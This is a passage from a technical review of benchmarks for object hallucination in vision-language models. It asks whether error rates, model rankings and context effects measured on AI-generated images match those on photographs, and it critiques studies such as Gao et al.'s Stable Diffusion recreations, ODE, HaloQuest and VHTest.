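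The real images found by DASH cause both kinds of error. PaliGemma mistook baobab trees for sausages and rubber boots for apples, which suggests that it was misled by resemblance. It also reported a bathtub in pictures of bath bombs and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides, probably because these things often appear together. A third kind of error may come from words with two meanings. LLaVA-NeXT reported beehives in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. These explanations are guesses from looking at the clusters, and nobody has tested them by changing one feature at a time.

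Resemblance and association can also cause an error together. Suppose the odds of a knife beside a banana on a plate are 1 to 4, and the altered stem's appearance is eight times as likely if there is a knife as if there isn't. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a knife. On a lawn, the initial odds might be 1 to 100, and the same stem would raise them to 8 to 100. The model would then report a knife only when both the plate and the altered stem are present, so neither would be the sole cause.

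Testing four images, with the ordinary and the altered banana each shown on a plate and on a lawn, would help separate the two influences. If the model reports a knife wherever the altered stem appears, the stem's resemblance to a knife is enough to cause the error. If it does so only on the plate, the surroundings matter as well. Asking the model to draw a box around the knife would also help, since a box around the stem, rather than an empty part of the plate, would suggest that the model misread the stem's shape. The distinction matters in practice because more accurate vision could correct a misread stem but might do little to stop the model from inferring cutlery from plates.

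### Confirming a failure and its cause

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into the search. It alters both the image and the wording and looks for errors that occur only when both have changed. It tests matching, reasoning and question answering in general, not just object hallucination.

They begin with an image and a question that the model answers correctly. One program edits the image by swapping some of the visual building blocks from which it can be reconstructed, and another rewrites the text. Each test has four image-text pairs: the original image with the original text, the edited image with the original text, the original image with the rewritten text, and the edited image with the rewritten text. The "original" image is also a reconstruction by the same program, so all four pairs share any flaws that reconstruction introduces. GHOST's transfer test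 would benefit from the same control.

An edit can also change the right answer, in which case a different response is not an error. A judge model therefore checks whether the expected answer still holds before it receives the tested model's response. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures. Human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures, depending on the experiment.

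With Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search found 112 to 250 failures per 1,000 combined tests in which the model had answered correctly after each change alone. For models whose probabilities are available, Duan and colleagues also tested whether the two changes reinforced each other or merely added up. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose the margin is 3.0 for the original pair, 1.0 with only the image edited and 1.5 with only the text rewritten. The changes lower it by 2.0 and 1.5, so together they should bring it to −0.5, an error that requires no interaction. If the separate margins were 2.0 and 2.5, the predicted margin would be 1.5, and an error would mean that the changes together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Only 16.5% of the failures with available probabilities were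 of this second kind.

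## Comparing generated images with photographs and with each other

DASH ends its search with real images from the web, so its results do not depend on how closely generated images resemble photographs. Most of the other tests score models on generated images directly. Whether those scores say anything about photographs depends on what a researcher wants to know:

- **Absolute scores:** Does a model make errors equally often on both kinds of image?
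- **Ranking:** Do the models that do best on generated images also do best on photographs?
- **Effects:** Does a manipulated feature, such as a keyboard, change a model's answers by the same amount on both?

The answers can differ. In this invented example, two models say whether a desk has a mouse on it.

| False-yes rate | With keyboard | Without keyboard | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, photographs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
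| Model A, generated images | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model B, photographs | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model B, generated images | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The generated images overstate every error rate by 0.10, but they rank the models correctly and give the right context effects.

Errors in the answer key can have a similar result. If the same share *e* of images with and without a keyboard contains an unrequested mouse, and the model detects these mice equally well in both sets, the observed context effect is (1 − *e*) times the true one. With *e* = 0.10 and a detection rate of 0.95, Model A's rates on photographs, 0.20 and 0.05, become 0.275 and 0.14. The lower rate nearly triples, but the effect falls only from 0.15 to 0.135.

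### Photographs recreated with Stable Diffusion

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, made the most direct comparison by recreating the photographs in POPE and AMBER with Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 used human annotations to correct the description and shorten it to about the length the generator accepts. Stable Diffusion generated several candidate images with different seeds. The team discarded candidates in which a segmentation program found more or fewer objects than in the photograph. From the rest, they chose images that a perceptual similarity measure rated as close to the photograph and that CLIP rated as a good match for the annotations.

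LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL had worse absolute scores on generated images than on photographs. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random questions fell from 90.00% on photographs to 84.37% on generated images, and its CHAIR score for hallucinated objects in AMBER descriptions rose from 7.2% to 12.1%. Qwen-VL's accuracy on the same POPE questions fell by 7.7 points, and its CHAIR score rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. The gap in descriptions persisted with prompts for brief or detailed captions. Hallucinated objects clustered near the beginning of descriptions of photographs but were spread more evenly through descriptions of generated images.

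The models ranked almost the same on generated images as on photographs. All five models kept their order of accuracy in each of POPE's three conditions. On AMBER's overall score, which covers six models, only LLaVA-v1 and MiniGPT-4 13B changed places, and they had been less than a point apart on photographs.

Gao and colleagues also found that models answered yes less often about generated images, and concluded that such images make them less confident. On random questions, the yes rate fell from 51.2% to 45.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 38.1% to 31.1% for Qwen-VL. The other three models' rates changed by at most about 3 points, except for a reported 40-point drop for mPLUG-Owl, which must be a misprint because its F1 score stayed the same.

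Since half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, the accuracy *A* and the yes rate *Y* together show which answers changed. The rate of correct yeses *s* and the false-yes rate *h* are

$$s = A + Y - 0.5 \qquad h = Y - A + 0.5$$

This table shows the results of applying the formulas to the published scores. "Associated" is the POPE condition that uses absent objects that often appear with those in the photograph. All figures are percentages.

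| Model and absent objects | False yes: photographs | False yes: generated | Correct yes: photographs | Correct yes: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 11.2 | 10.8 | 91.2 | 79.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, associated | 31.5 | 29.9 | 90.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 2.0 | 2.7 | 74.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-VL, associated | 9.5 | 10.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 |

On POPE, the generated images hardly changed how often these two models reported absent objects. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from objects listed as present in the answer key. A general loss of confidence should also have lowered the false-yes rates, especially LLaVA-1.5's rate for associated objects, which at 31.5% was high enough for a drop to show.

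The table also gives evidence on whether effects measured on generated images carry over to photographs. Asking about associated instead of random absent objects raised LLaVA-1.5's false-yes rate by 20 points on photographs and 19 on generated images. For Qwen-VL, the increase was about 8 points on both. The effects were nearly the same even though absolute accuracy differed by 5 to 8 points between the two kinds of image. This is encouraging for tests of co-occurrence, although the effect comes from changing the question, not the picture.

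### Did all the objects survive the copying?

The models may have confirmed fewer of the objects listed as present because they recognize generated objects less well, or because some of those objects were missing from the generated images. The answer key came from the photographs, so if Stable Diffusion left out a cup, a model that correctly said there was no cup was marked wrong.

Let *m* be the share of supposedly present objects that are missing from the generated images. If a model recognizes the remaining objects as well as it does in photographs, the yes rate for supposedly present objects becomes

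$$s_{\text{generated}} = (1-m)\,s + m\,h \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{s - s_{\text{generated}}}{s - h}$$

Here *h* is the rate at which the model reports the missing objects anyway. If *h* is set to each model's false-yes rate for random absent objects, omissions would explain the whole loss if *m* were about 15% for LLaVA-1.5 or 21% for Qwen-VL. These estimates should agree because both models saw the same images. The higher false-yes rates for associated objects are probably better values for *h*, because an object missing from a copied scene usually fits the rest of that scene. They give 19% and 23%, which are closer together.

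Without a filter, a fifth of the objects could quite possibly be missing, since even the later Stable Diffusion 2.1 included both of two requested objects in only 51% of GenEval's images. The segmentation filter should have caught many omissions, but if the program missed a small cup in the photograph, it would not require one in the copy, even though COCO's human annotators had listed the cup. The paper reports no human check of the finished images. Having people look for the listed objects in a few hundred of them would largely show whether that many are missing.

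Omissions explain less of the increase in CHAIR. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered 50.8% of the listed objects on AMBER's photographs and 43.6% on the copies. Suppose it mentioned 100 objects in a batch of photographs and hallucinated about 7 of them. On the copies, it would mention about 80 real objects instead of 93. If it still hallucinated about 7, CHAIR would be 7.2 / 86.8, or 8.3%. For CHAIR to reach 12.1%, the number of unlisted objects it mentions would have to rise to about 11. Some of those 11 may be objects that Stable Diffusion added and the model described correctly.

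AMBER's existence questions avoid the problem of omissions, because they all concern objects absent from the photographs. The results are mixed:

| False-yes rate on AMBER | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 17.2% | 39.8% |

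Gao and colleagues attribute Qwen-VL's contrary result to its tendency to say no, which raises its score on these one-sided questions. That tendency explains a good score on both kinds of image, but it would explain the improvement only if generated images made the model say no to absent objects more often, and on POPE they did not. The increase for MiniGPT-4 13B is the paper's best evidence that generated images can cause more false yes answers, although unrequested objects in the images could have contributed.

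Some of the largest losses were on questions about attributes and relations, where Qwen-VL's accuracy fell by 11.7 and 15.7 points respectively. The segmentation filter compares lists of objects, so it would pass a copy in which a standing dog is now sitting or is on the other side of a bench. The similarity scores might catch such a change, but they are not designed to check individual details.

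### The projection layer

Gao and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of the gap. A multimodal model encodes an image as lists of numbers, and a projection module then converts these into a form the language model can process. Some models use a linear layer or a few stacked layers for this. Others use a Q-former, a small network that extracts a fixed number of summaries from the image.

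Gao and colleagues measured how far each generated image was from its photograph after this conversion. Both the distances and the hallucination gap were larger in a version of MiniGPT-4 with a Q-former than in one without. The gap in AMBER's overall score was 6.41 points for a LLaVA model with a single linear layer and 4.35 for one with several. They conclude that the projection module amplifies small differences between generated images and photographs.

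The experiment does not isolate the module. "Turning off" the Q-former meant switching to another released model, which was built on LLaMA 2 instead of Vicuna, and the two LLaVA models also had different language models. Any of these differences could have changed how often the models hallucinate. The distances are also ambiguous, because a copy that lacks a cup should be some distance from the photograph even in a perfect model. A much stronger test would be to retrain one model with only its projection module changed and test it on pairs that people have checked.

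### COCO, the internet and Stable Diffusion

Tu and colleagues view generated images more favourably in *ODE*. They tested InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 on COCO photographs used in POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. One model had F1 scores of 70.3, 56.4 and 51.0 on the three sources, and the other had 66.6, 59.8 and 51.6. They attribute the higher COCO scores to possible contamination and describe the difference between internet and generated images as minimal.

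That difference was 5.4 points for one model and 8.2 for the other. For the second model, it was larger than the 6.8-point difference between COCO and internet photographs that they treat as a sign of contamination. The absolute scores on generated images are therefore closer to those on internet photographs than to those on COCO, but they don't match either. With only two models, we can learn almost nothing about ranking from this comparison, and it does not test an effect.

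Contamination is a plausible explanation for the higher COCO scores, since developers used COCO heavily in training, but there are at least three others. The models may have learned COCO's typical scenes and 80 categories without having seen the test photographs. The COCO photographs may show easier objects. People labelled COCO, so its answer key may contain fewer errors than one made with a detector. Tu and colleagues describe the three sources as having the same distribution of content, but they acknowledge in their supplement that the internet and generated images differ in their specific concepts.

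New photographs of scenes like those in COCO, labelled by people in the same way, would help separate these explanations. If models did as well on them as on the old photographs, contamination with the test images could not be the main cause. The same control would be useful for Gao and colleagues' POPE results, because a model that had memorized a photograph's caption might confirm objects in it that the model could not recognize in a new image of the same kind of scene.

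### What overlapping clouds leave out

As further support, Tu and colleagues generated counterparts of 1,004 natural images, converted both groups into CLIP features, and reduced these features to two dimensions. The natural and generated images largely overlap in the resulting plot. This indicates that CLIP encodes the two groups in broadly similar ways, but groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate using the full features.

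Suppose each image has 768 independent features, and the averages of the two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on every feature. In a plot of any two features, the groups would look identical. Over all 768, however, the averages are 0.1 × √768 = 2.8 standard deviations apart, and a simple classifier could sort about 92% of the images correctly. Methods for drawing such plots are more sophisticated than picking two features, but they also have to discard most of the information.

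The features can omit details that matter. For example, CLIP may give nearly the same features to a cluttered desk with a mouse and the same desk without one. VHTest relied on this weakness when it searched for different photographs that CLIP rated as almost identical. Overlap between the feature clouds of generated images and photographs also does not show whether each generated image matches its own photograph or its answer key.

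AMBER contains 1,004 images and Jitao Sang is an author of both papers, so these may be the same photographs that Gao and colleagues recreated. If so, the photographs and their copies look alike in such a plot even though LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score was 7.2% on the photographs and 12.1% on the copies.

In another plot, contaminated photographs form a separate cluster, while generated images lie close to uncontaminated photographs. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that generated images are suitable for tests. But training on a photograph doesn't change how it looks, so the contaminated photographs probably differ from the others in content or style. That difference could also explain why models score differently on them.

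### Correlated scores in HaloQuest

The most striking result on ranking comes from *HaloQuest*, where Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on generated images and on photographs. The test set has 391 questions about generated images and 217 about photographs. The agreement is, if anything, more impressive because the two sets of scores come from different pictures and different questions.

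A high correlation is easier to reach when models vary widely in ability, though. The 16 models in the main comparison scored from 7.4% to 74.7% on generated images, and three commercial models were far ahead of the rest. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92. That is still high, but individual models can rank differently on the two kinds of image. BLIP2 12B beat MiniGPT-4 13B on generated images (24.8% to 18.2%) but lost to it on photographs (14.3% to 18.9%). With so few questions, this reversal could be due to chance.

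The absolute scores agree less well. Fourteen of the 16 models did better on generated images, and BEiT-3 scored 41.2% on them but 26.3% on photographs. All models in SpuriVerse also scored higher on generated images, but Gao and colleagues found the opposite. Because the direction varies, no fixed correction could convert a score on generated images into one on photographs. The difference depends on which pictures and questions a benchmark contains.

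### Nearly equal totals in HalluWord

The more recent *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly equal error rates for the two kinds of image. The dataset contains answers from six small multimodal models, including Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, to 750 questions about AI-generated images and 750 about other images. Two larger models marked the hallucinated words, and people reviewed the cases where those models disagreed. Hallucinated words appeared in 58.04% of the answers about generated images and 56.07% of the answers about other images.

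The two groups of images did not have matched questions. According to the published counts, all the generated images came from HaloQuest and VHTest, both designed to provoke errors. The other images came from A-OKVQA, CV-Bench and MMVP, whose error rates ranged from 43.8% to 68.2%, so a different mix of these three sources could easily have reversed the two-point difference. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups differ in their questions and do not isolate the effect of image generation.

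The totals may also be close partly because of how the 1,500 questions were selected. In the much larger pool left for training and validation, about 31% of answers contained a hallucination for the three photographic sources, compared with 49% for HaloQuest and VHTest. HaloQuest's share of that pool includes photographs, so this is not a clean comparison either. But error rates are higher in the benchmark than in the pool for every source, and more than twice as high for CV-Bench (68.2% compared with 30.7%).

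The result also depends on whether hallucination is measured by answer or by word. Generated images have the higher rate by answer but the lower rate by word, with 7.86% of words hallucinated compared with 9.40% for the other images. The order can change because an answer with one wrong word in twenty counts as much as an answer with one in three when measured by answer, but much less when measured by word.

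### Tests with newer generators

Images from older generators may have been too poor. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of everyday culture, for example by showing a dish and asking which region it comes from. On a comparison set, models scored only 1.7% lower with images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than with real images selected by people. This suggests that images from a newer generator can give nearly the same absolute scores as real ones.

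The averages can be similar even if errors in opposite directions cancel out. The prompts named both the item and the region, so the generator could have added regional clothing or tableware that made some answers easier to guess. It could also have drawn unfamiliar dishes badly, which would make other answers harder. Recognizing a region is also a different task from noticing that a mouse is missing, where one small unrequested object makes the image unusable.

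Other recent comparisons point in different directions:

- *MM-SCALE* (2026) tests moral judgments about pictured situations. When its developers replaced generated images with 1,000 photographs that had matching captions, two summary scores changed by at most 0.01.
- *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares models' descriptions of city scenes with people's. Agreement was lower on 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes than on 50 photographs, but the models ranked the same. The two sets showed different places.
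- *What's in Common?* (2025) tests whether models can tell which objects several scenes share. Synthetic scenes were generally harder than real ones, and the gap was smaller for weaker models. The paper suggests that unfamiliar backgrounds and sizes contributed, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control.

*What's in Common?* reports a smaller gap for weaker models, which suggests that synthetic images may make models harder to rank. If strong models lose more than weak ones on these images, their scores move closer together, and fewer questions separate them reliably.

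Evidence about effects is the scarcest. *BYO-Eval* (2025) has a suitable design, although it tests counting in highly structured scenes. It compares synthetic pictures of one to eight chess pieces with photographs of the same arrangements on a real chess set. For most models, performance varied with the number of pieces in much the same way on both. Qu and Xie's test of CLIP is more relevant to co-occurrence. The gap between frequent and rare pairs was roughly similar on FLUX images and on photographs with companion objects pasted in. The causes may differ, however, because further training greatly reduced the gap only on the photographs.

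No one has yet added and removed the same object in matched photographs and generated images, asked a model the same question about each image, and compared the two context effects.

### FLUX against Stable Diffusion in ODE

If generated images were interchangeable, it would not matter which generator made them. *ODE* seems to show that it matters enormously. Tu and colleagues published these F1 scores on existence questions for Long-tail pairs, which seldom appear together:

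| Model | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 26.6 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4 | 92.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.5 | 33.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.8 | 68.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.6 | 71.3 |

But the comparison illustrates how to update the benchmark and was not designed to test generators. Because an update introduces new pairs of objects and new attributes, the content changed along with the generator. Tu and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the models understand the various concepts.

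The mix of questions changed too. The earlier equations for ODE's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 67% of the FLUX questions were about absent objects. For four of the five models, the Stable Diffusion scores imply about 41%. This difference affects precision, and therefore the F1 score, even if a model behaves the same way with both sets of images.

The mix cannot explain everything, because the false-yes rate does not depend on it. CogVLM's rate was 84% with FLUX and 17% with Stable Diffusion. A likely cause is that the absent objects were easier to rule out in the Stable Diffusion set. Image quality is an unlikely cause. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the older and weaker generator, yet CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5 confirmed about 99% of the objects in its images. Either the new pairs were easy to draw and recognize, or the filter kept only very clear pictures.

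The MiniGPT-4 row also contains an error. Its FLUX figures are identical to the supplement's figures for Fictional pairs, whose members never appear together in the source data. The supplement gives an F1 score of 63.9 for Long-tail pairs, so MiniGPT-4 scored higher with Stable Diffusion, like the other four models.

### Thirty counting questions per generator

*VHTest* includes a deliberate comparison of four image generators. Huang and colleagues made about 30 counting questions with each generator and tested three models on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

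| Model | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 23.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 is the most effective at causing errors, but it leads Midjourney by only one answer (13 correct out of 90, compared with 14).

GPT-4V's scores with DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL differ more, at 7 and 15 correct out of 30. Even here, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 12% to 41% and from 33% to 67%. The difference of 27 points has a margin of error of about 23, and it is the largest of the six differences between generators for that model, so chance would have had several opportunities to produce it. Detecting a true difference of 10 points reliably would take several hundred questions per generator. (The 42.9% for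 Stable Diffusion 2.1 is not possible with 30 questions, but 12 out of 28 would give it.)

The prompts and questions differed between generators, and a larger sample would not fix that. DALL-E 3 received VHTest's description of what makes counting hard and rewrote it. The other generators drew poor pictures from that description, so GPT-4 wrote separate prompts for them. People then wrote questions to suit each picture. One generator may therefore have drawn eight overlapping birds while another drew three well-separated vases, and the scores would differ even if both drew equally well.

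A fair test would fix the prompts, the number of objects, the filter and the questions, and change only the generator. Human labels would then show whether a generator had changed the models' behaviour or only the answer key. Using several generators would also make the images more varied. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) reports that recent generators match their prompts well but produce much less varied content than natural image collections. A hundred images from one generator may therefore reveal less than a hundred photographs.

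### When the generator and the tested model share parts

Some generators share components or training data with the models tested on their images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, and LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder to process pictures. Both models also learned partly from images in LAION, a collection gathered from the web. A company can also test its multimodal model on pictures from its own generator.

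A test could be too easy if the generator uses CLIP's text encoder and the model being tested uses CLIP's image encoder. The two encoders were trained together to match pictures with captions, so the generator may draw objects in a way that the image encoder readily recognizes. Selecting images by their CLIP scores, as Gao and colleagues did, should strengthen this advantage. LLaVA-1.5 still did worse on their generated images than on photographs, so any advantage was too small to offset the other differences between them.

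A shared association could also make a test too hard. If the generator and the model being tested have both learned that keyboards come with mice, the generator will tend to add mice that are not in the answer key, and the model will tend to report them. If people remove the images with an extra mouse, the remaining images may still contain vague mouse-like shapes, which are most likely to mislead a model with the same association.

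Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, directly tested whether a model has an advantage on images it generated. Their benchmark uses crowded scenes with many similar objects, and they made its synthetic images with Gemini 2.5 Pro after finding that Grok-4 and FLUX followed prompts less well. In a pilot with several models, they found no sign that Gemini did better on its own images, and a model from another developer scored highest.

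The top score alone would not rule out an advantage, because the other model may simply be better. The relevant quantity is how much the gap between the two models changes:

$$\text{advantage} = (a_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}) - (a_{\text{other}} - b_{\text{other}})$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of the model related to the generator, and *b* is that of an unrelated model. "Own" refers to images from the related generator, and "other" to comparable images from elsewhere. If the related model scores 60% and the unrelated one 62% on the "own" images, and they score 50% and 60% on the "other" images, the related model trails by 2 points on the first set and 10 on the second. Its relative advantage on its own generator's images is therefore −2 − (−10) = 8 points.

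Photographs can serve as the comparison images if their content matches that of the generated ones. Images from a second, unrelated generator would be better, because they would also show whether the model related to the first generator is just good with generated images in general. Using the same prompts with two companies' generators, and testing both companies' multimodal models on all the images, would measure any advantage each model has on images from its own company's generator.
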